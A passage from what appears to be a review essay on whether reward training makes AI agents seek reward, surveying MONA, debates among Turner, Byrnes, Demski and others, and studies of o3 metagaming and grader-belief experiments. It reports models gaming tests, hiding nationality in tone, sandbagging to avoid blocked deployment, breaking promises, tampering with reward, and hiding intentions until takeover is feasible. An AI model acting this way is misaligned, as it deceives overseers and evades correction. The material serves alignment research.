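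Byrnes is sceptical of the training methods Christiano proposed for these problems (the "IDA" in the title is iterated distillation and amplification), but he thinks human pride shows that the basic mechanism can work. In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers this plan, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the plan immediately feels bad. Alex may still go ahead for other reasons, but the imagined disapproval counts against the plan.

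A reader objected that nothing corrects the imagined Hugh if his opinions drift away from what is good. Byrnes replied that the post contains no plan for aligning AI. He offers pride as a case that researchers could study, but does not know whether it leads to a solution.

### Training with approval instead of outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned approval of single actions into a training method and tested it. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Rohin Shah, who disputed Turner's case against grader-optimisation, is the senior author. At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA reinforce actions according to different totals:

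- ordinary: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …
- MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ

Aᵢ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. The training is short-sighted because later rewards don't affect how it adjusts the current action. The agent can still learn long-term strategies, but only where the overseer can see how each step helps.

Approval is a value estimate used as a reward. In the example by Marklund and colleagues, using a value estimate this way kept an agent at the means forever. MONA avoids this problem because it never adds up approval from different steps, so the agent would move on from the means, as a value-guided planner does.

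Farquhar and colleagues prove with a causal influence diagram that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It therefore gains nothing by preparing to tamper with a later reward or by protecting its reward function from a later change. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

#### Three environments

The researchers built three environments in which an agent could exploit the reward only by combining several steps. The first two used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and gave both training methods the same rewards for each step.

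In the programming environment, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but scored poorly on hidden tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did better on the hidden tests.

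In the loan environment, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject it. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to pass on the nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

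The penalty seems to have contributed little to this. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed it, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third environment was a grid world in which an agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point and each step costs 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push both in and score twice. Agents trained with a long horizon learned to do this. The MONA agent, whose approval came from the value function of a well-behaved policy, pushed in only one box.

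A further experiment added random errors to the approval. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, closer to the horizons at which it would block the camera. Even with large errors, some horizons produced the intended behaviour.

These environments show that the method can remove an exploit that needs several steps, but they give little idea of how common such exploits are. The researchers designed each environment to contain such an exploit, and they told the programming model that it was a bad programmer to give it room to improve.

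#### Approval that depends on results

MONA stops working if the approval depends on what actually happens. In one test in the loan environment, the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-maker decided when given the rewritten application. The model being trained learned to express nationality through its tone, the frozen copy responded to that tone, and the exploit returned.

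Outcomes can influence approval less directly. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could use a prediction market to judge actions. But they warn that traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up an action that the overseer would have rejected. In their experiments, approval depended on how useful an action looked in advance, which they expect will often be the right choice.

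The method also does not prevent exploits that fit in one step. In the programming environment, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers would therefore have to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge reliably, which might mean very small steps for a very capable agent. MONA only avoids rewarding longer exploits, so a model could still pursue one because of its earlier training.

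Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most exploits. They intended it for systems whose plans people cannot judge, but with such systems it would also rule out good strategies that nobody understands. Their example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer judging it in advance would probably not have approved it.

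## Does training on reward produce an agent that wants reward?

An agent that wants reward has a reason to take control of the source of that reward. The grid-world agents in the last section were designed with their aims. Developers who train a neural network choose only the reward and the training algorithm, and any aim the network has comes from training. Researchers disagree about how often training produces reward seeking, in which an agent acts in order to obtain reward or a high score as such.

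### Turner's claim

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes an agent but does not usually become its main aim. When a reward arrives, the training algorithm identifies which of the agent's internal computations led to it, a step called credit assignment, and then strengthens them. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing the rubbish and the bin, so training strengthens tendencies such as picking up rubbish when it comes into view. Training cannot strengthen an interest in the button if the robot has never considered it.

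Later the robot may learn what the button does. It can then predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often and collect less rubbish. If it already wants rubbish in bins, this is a reason not to press the button. Turner thinks people usually avoid stimulating their own reward systems directly for the same reason. They care about other things, such as their dogs, and do not want to stop caring about them.

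Training selects for behaviour that earns reward, but Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot in a maze earns reward exactly when it reaches the only red object, seeking red objects will score as well as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for animals that passed on their genes, but it produced people who mostly want other things.

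Turner limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn without a world model. He also expects capable agents to have some weaker interest in reward alongside their main aims.

He has since changed one part of the argument. In 2022 he saw no more reason to expect that a robot early in training in a blue room would put rubbish away for the sake of reward than for the sake of the blue walls. In 2025 he wrote that he had not understood how pretraining on text would change this. A language model's pretraining text includes material about rewards and graders, so the model may already reason about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and training can strengthen that reasoning. He says experiments will have to settle the matter.

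### Which ideas get the credit

Turner's restriction excludes planners with a learned value function, which Steven Byrnes discusses in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He suggests that an unexpected reward makes an agent want whatever it was thinking about at the time. Sometimes the agent will be thinking about the reward itself, so it could come to want reward. Byrnes gives three considerations that affect whether this happens.

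If credit goes mainly to whatever came just before the surprise, the agent is less likely to come to want the reward signal itself, because the signal arrives too late to get credit. The order of learning also matters, because an idea gets no credit if one learned earlier already predicts the reward, as in Byrnes's candy example. Psychologists call this blocking. Finally, learning may favour simple functions of sensory input over abstract ideas. If an agent can see its reward as a number on a screen, this bias could favour the number over an abstract idea such as a satisfied customer. Byrnes says he is still confused about how such a bias works in the brain.

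An agent that learns to value its task before it can observe its reward may not learn to value the reward itself. Suppose the warehouse robot rates a plan by adding up a weight for each idea in it, and each delivery earns a reward of 10. After months of deliveries, "parcels on the dock" has a weight of 10. The developers then install a display that shows the reward. The display reads 10 after each delivery, which the robot already expected, so "a high number on the display" keeps its weight of 0. If the display had been there from the start and training had split the credit equally, each idea would have ended up with a weight of 5.

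The parcels keep their advantage only while they predict reward perfectly. Suppose the reward model sometimes gives 10 by mistake, each time for a different reason. The parcels don't predict these rewards, but the display does. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first mistake raises the display's weight from 0 to 1. The predicted reward for an ordinary delivery is now 11, so training lowers both weights until they add up to 10 again, at 9.5 for the parcels and 0.5 for the display. After 14 such mistakes, with many ordinary deliveries between them, the display has more than half the total weight.

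Errors in a reward model can teach an agent to want reward, even if it began by wanting the task done. One critic of Turner argued that a policy of choosing whatever should bring reward will outperform one of trying to complete the task, unless the reward matches task completion perfectly, which is a very strong condition. But the errors take time to change what an agent wants, and an agent that already wants the task done and understands how it learns might avoid the experiences that would change its aim.

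Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive for reward, in which an agent wants more reward if all else is equal, from a strong one, in which it wants only reward. He expects weak drives, because learning also assigns some of the credit for reward to other ideas. Similarly, almost everyone likes to feel good, but people generally care at least a little about other things.

A weak drive can still determine what an agent does if the available reward is large enough. Suppose the robot gives parcels a weight of 8 and the display a weight of 2. It has no reason to skip a delivery to make the display read 10, because tampering would be worth 2 and delivering is worth 10. But if it can make the display read 100, and the value it places on the display grows in proportion to the number, tampering is worth 20 and it stops delivering.

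Byrnes suggests that developers could find the concept of reward inside the agent's world model and fix its desirability at neutral. He thinks controlling a robot with a literal reward button is a bad idea, although he doesn't think the robot would necessarily want to seize the button.

### Can training remove a desire for reward?

Abram Demski agrees with Turner that training an agent by reinforcement learning does not by definition make it seek control of its reward. But he worries that no feedback would discourage an agent that did seek it, because an accurate model of the process that produces the rewards will predict them at least as well as any other model of similar competence.

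A robot that aims at clean rooms loses reward whenever its reward model wrongly scores a messy room above a clean one, but a robot that aims at the reward model's score does not. Punishing attempts to tamper doesn't distinguish the two aims, because a robot that wants reward and expects the punishment will also avoid tampering.

Turner replied that training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action, and that an agent's aims are not competing hypotheses about where reward comes from. If an agent makes diamonds because it wants diamonds, and this already earns a high reward, training is unlikely to add a desire for reward. He therefore thinks developers can influence what an agent ends up wanting by choosing when to reward it. An agent that forms its aims before it knows about training may never develop much interest in the training process.

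Demski doubted, with low confidence, that the order of experience matters so much in deep neural networks. As he understands them, a piece of training data changes a network in much the same way whether it comes early or late. He thought this might be truer of language models than of other agents trained by reinforcement learning. Turner replied with the example of an agent that wants diamonds, finds out about its training and sets its own learning rate to zero. No later reward could make that agent care about reward, although few agents could set their own learning rate to zero.

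Both arguments can be correct, since Demski argues that reward would not remove reward seeking from an agent that already has it, and Turner argues that reward need not create it. The warehouse calculation suggests that whether an agent learns to seek reward depends heavily on how often the reward fails to match performance on the task during training.

### Do capable planners pursue reward?

Seth Herd, who studied dopamine and decision-making as a neuroscientist, argues that Turner's claim does not cover the systems that matter most. He expects those systems to choose actions by predicting their consequences. If an agent picks the action with the highest estimated total future reward, and its estimates are fairly accurate, then it pursues reward.

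People seem to be a counterexample, since they make sacrifices and often say they would refuse a machine that offered a lifetime of perfect simulated experiences. Herd argues that people do pursue reward, but badly. They imagine a few striking outcomes and roughly average how rewarding each seems, so the vivid suffering of the family they would leave behind outweighs all the pleasure the machine would bring. He expects a more rational person, or a more capable AI, to come closer to maximising reward.

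A reader replied that the effect must be weak if it exists at all, because some very rational people do the opposite when reward conflicts directly with what they value. Herd said his answer rested on theory and that he knew of no research that tested the question directly in people.

Herd's argument works if the value function acts as a belief about future reward. If it acts as a desire, greater intelligence would improve the agent's predictions without necessarily changing what it wants. His conclusion therefore applies to planners that update their ratings when they learn more about reward, and not every capable planner has to do this.

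Herd also notes that an agent would need to plan a good deal to keep its reward coming after it had tampered. Its other motives would influence that planning, so an agent that cared about people's welfare might not carry out the plan.

### Algorithms that a network learns inside itself

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that Turner's claim can fail even for the methods it covers, because a simple training algorithm can produce a network that contains a more sophisticated algorithm, which may pursue reward.

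His example is a game with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A network with no input learns to pull the left lever. If the developers stop training it and then swap the levers, it keeps pulling the left one. They could instead train a network with memory that receives its past rewards as input. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switches to the other, even though its parameters haven't changed. The training algorithm contains no model of the game, but the network acts as if it had one.

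Bayes' rule shows why it might take five pulls. Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, so a failure is four times as likely after a swap. If the prior chance of a recent swap is one in 1,000, five failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by 4⁵, or 1,024, which raises its probability to just over 50%.

Branwen adds that the reverse can also happen. Developers could replace the second network with one line of code that switches levers when too few recent pulls have earned a reward. Similarly, a planning algorithm can train a policy that copies its decisions using little compute.

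The example shows that a developer cannot tell what an agent pursues from the name of its training algorithm. It is weaker evidence about whether the network wants reward, because the task consists only of finding the lever that gives reward. A network that wanted to find the right lever, and used past rewards as clues, would behave the same way. An experimenter could distinguish the two aims only by offering the network a way to get reward without pulling the right lever.

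### Tampering as the optimal policy

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that, under what they call mild assumptions, the policy with the highest expected reward in the long run for a general AI agent is to take control of its reward, if it can, and to stop people from interfering. The agent's reward is a number in the memory of a computer, and that computer is part of the world the agent acts in. Reinforcement learning theory assumes instead that the source of reward lies outside that world.

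If the cleaning robot wanted reward, it could apply this reasoning to tampering with its reward model. With γ at 0.99 per episode, cleaning for a reward of 5 per episode has a total value of 500, while altering the reward model to give 100 per episode is worth 10,000 if it succeeds. If a failed attempt means shutdown and no further reward, tampering is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 5%. Now suppose the chance is 10% today but would be 90% after another 100 episodes of cleaning. Tampering today is worth 1,000 and waiting is worth about 3,600, so the robot waits. For the same reason, Bengio and colleagues expect a capable agent to hide its intentions until it has a workable plan to take over.

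This calculation shows what a reward seeker would do, but it doesn't show that training produces one. The optimal policy is the best of all possible policies, but training reaches only those it can build up from behaviour the agent has tried. Bengio and colleagues accept that an agent would presumably get no chance to tamper during training. They expect it to work out later that a high number in memory was common to all its past successes, and they call tampering the uniquely correct way to generalise from those successes. However, an agent that wanted to do what people asked would have earned the same rewards, so the training data cannot single out either generalisation as the correct one.

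Some writers compare the agent to a bear cub that learns to do tricks for fish and, once it has grown into a grizzly, can take the fish from its trainer's hands. But the bear wanted fish all along and did the tricks to get them. The agent's reward is a number in a computer's memory that is used to adjust the agent. The agent wants that number only if training has made it want it, and whether training does this is the point in dispute.

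### What would count as reward seeking in a language model

Language models are trained policies. Developers first train a network to predict text and then adjust it with reinforcement learning. They don't build in a planner or a value function that ranks outcomes, so if a language model plans or values anything, it has learned to do so.

Reinforcement learning may favour thoughts about evaluation because they are useful in so many tasks. Thinking about reward could help a model both solve mazes and write sonnets, whereas a habit of picking up rubbish helps in one kind of task. A comment on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* suggests that training strengthens concepts such as tests, evaluators and success criteria whenever they help a model produce an answer that scores well. This is likely to happen at some point if the training tasks are varied enough. Turner allowed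 for something similar in 2022.

The comment discusses an experiment from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The paper uses "grader" for any process that scores a model's output, whether in training, testing or use. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the degree that the model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

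By this definition, cheating alone does not make a model a reward seeker. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped. Reward could have reinforced that habit without the model ever reasoning about rewards. A reward seeker, meanwhile, may never cheat if it believes that its grader rewards honesty. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

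### Two studies by Anthropic

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about biases in reward models. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and papers that treat some claim as true. They then tested the model on biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model generalised and behaved as it believed reward models preferred.

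This behaviour is reward seeking, because training never rewarded the bias and so could not have built a separate habit for it. The study shows that a language model can learn a general tendency to please reward models. Because the researchers set out to create such a model, the study does not show how often ordinary training produces this tendency.

In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published a study of reward hacking in production training. They found that models that learned to cheat for reward also misbehaved more on prompts unlike those in their training. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. Developers can partly prevent the wider misbehaviour by using training prompts whose instructions more closely match what the training rewards.

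The result shows that a learned habit of cheating can have broad effects, but it is weaker evidence of reward seeking, because a model can misbehave on an unrelated prompt without expecting any grader to approve.

### Models that reason about their graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied o3, a reasoning model, during reinforcement learning that aimed only to make it more capable, before any safety training. Because o3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, they could count how often that reasoning referred to scoring or oversight that the task did not mention. They call this metagaming.

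Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model said it was probably in such a test in 2% of them at the start of this period and in 20.6% by the end, although it had not trained on tests of this kind. It never said this in capability tests, but metagaming in the wider sense became more common in both kinds of test. In one task, the model had to send a safety board a copy of answers it had already given in private. It considered lying because the board could not check the copy, then wondered whether a hidden evaluation would compare the copy with the original answers.

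Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In a task that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives did make a difference. In another task, the researchers gave the model a reason to do badly by telling it that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. Its remarks about being in an evaluation increased over training in this version, but not in one where a score below the threshold would block deployment.

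On their own, these results show neither reward seeking nor a learned habit of cheating. A model can reason about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards. In the safety-board task, reasoning about reward increased, but the model misbehaved about as often at the end of the period as at the start. Successful cheating also remained very rare throughout this training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the evaluations from Anthropic's study of reward hacking and found no misaligned behaviour.

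A model may also keep track of its grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This suggests the model was using that representation to earn reward, as a reward seeker would, but it doesn't show that the model would follow its grader against its users.

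Some models also target the scoring process in their behaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Højmark and colleagues report that the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and that METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. This is consistent with reward seeking, but a learned habit of cheating could also explain it.

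### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The simplest test would be to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a late version of o3 from before safety training was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But models can recognise such a prompt as a test. One model sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that, so its answer looked like loyalty to the user but was reward seeking.

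Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented documents. Each set contained about 4,600 documents describing what one party preferred, for example that a grader gives higher scores to a certain style of code. The documents did not describe how AI models respond, so a model could not simply copy the behaviour.

A model that believes its grader prefers a style may adopt that style because it assumes users want the same thing. In early trials, for example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

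To prevent this, they made two copies of each model and gave each copy two sets of documents with opposite preferences. In one copy's documents, the grader G prefers style f and another party D, such as the users, prefers the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse this. If R is how often a copy uses style f, the measure is

R(G prefers f, D prefers the alternative) − R(G prefers the alternative, D prefers f)

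If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 20%, the difference is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would score about zero, and one that followed the users would score below zero.

They applied this to several versions of o3 saved during its capability training, using three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The difference in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, the difference changed much less.

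Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to complete its task. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
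|---|---|---|
| Early in capability training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in capability training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise nearly as often before it read any documents. The fall to 9% is striking because the model became more honest when it believed its grader wanted honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. A second honesty test gave a similar result.

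Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public parameters, to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party each time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained another version to cheat for reward. Its average difference in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The score rose far less for a second model, in which Redwood thought the cheating was less ingrained.

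Of the studies described here, this is the best evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can increase reward seeking. It contradicts a broad reading of Turner's claim but fits his later comment about pretraining. The result applies to the tested tasks and to a model without safety training. The researchers also cannot rule out that some difference between the documents made one party's preference more persuasive.

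The experiment also doesn't show why the model follows its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid being changed or to gain influence later. The result also doesn't show that the model searches for the highest-scoring plan, as a reward-model optimiser does. Training may instead have given it a general tendency to do whatever it thinks graders like.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that some behaviour of Claude Opus looks more like obeying an overpowering urge than pursuing a goal. The model rarely acts on facts that should matter if it wanted to satisfy users, or even to fool an undiscerning judge. One of the researchers behind the o3 experiment replied that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. Both could be right about different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues treat reward seeking as something a model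 may do in one kind of task but not in another.

### Does later training remove it?

OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it, and the effects differed from test to test. The figures below are from Schoen and Nitishinskaya.

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misaligned actions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Doing badly on purpose to avoid a loss of abilities or deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

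In a third test, which asked the model to fix an impossible software problem, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

The improvement on falsified records may have come from the model learning to be honest for the intended reasons, or from it learning to stop writing about its graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which. Demski described this difficulty. A model that wants a high score can pass safety training by working out what that training rewards. When it guesses wrong, correcting its beliefs about the grader may be easier than acquiring a new aim.

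Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. Software and human reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* says the rates were probably higher when o3 was in use, because the Codex sample presumably came from newer models. It adds that safety training had not completely undone the tendency in o3, and that the biggest open question was how much of it the training had merely hidden.
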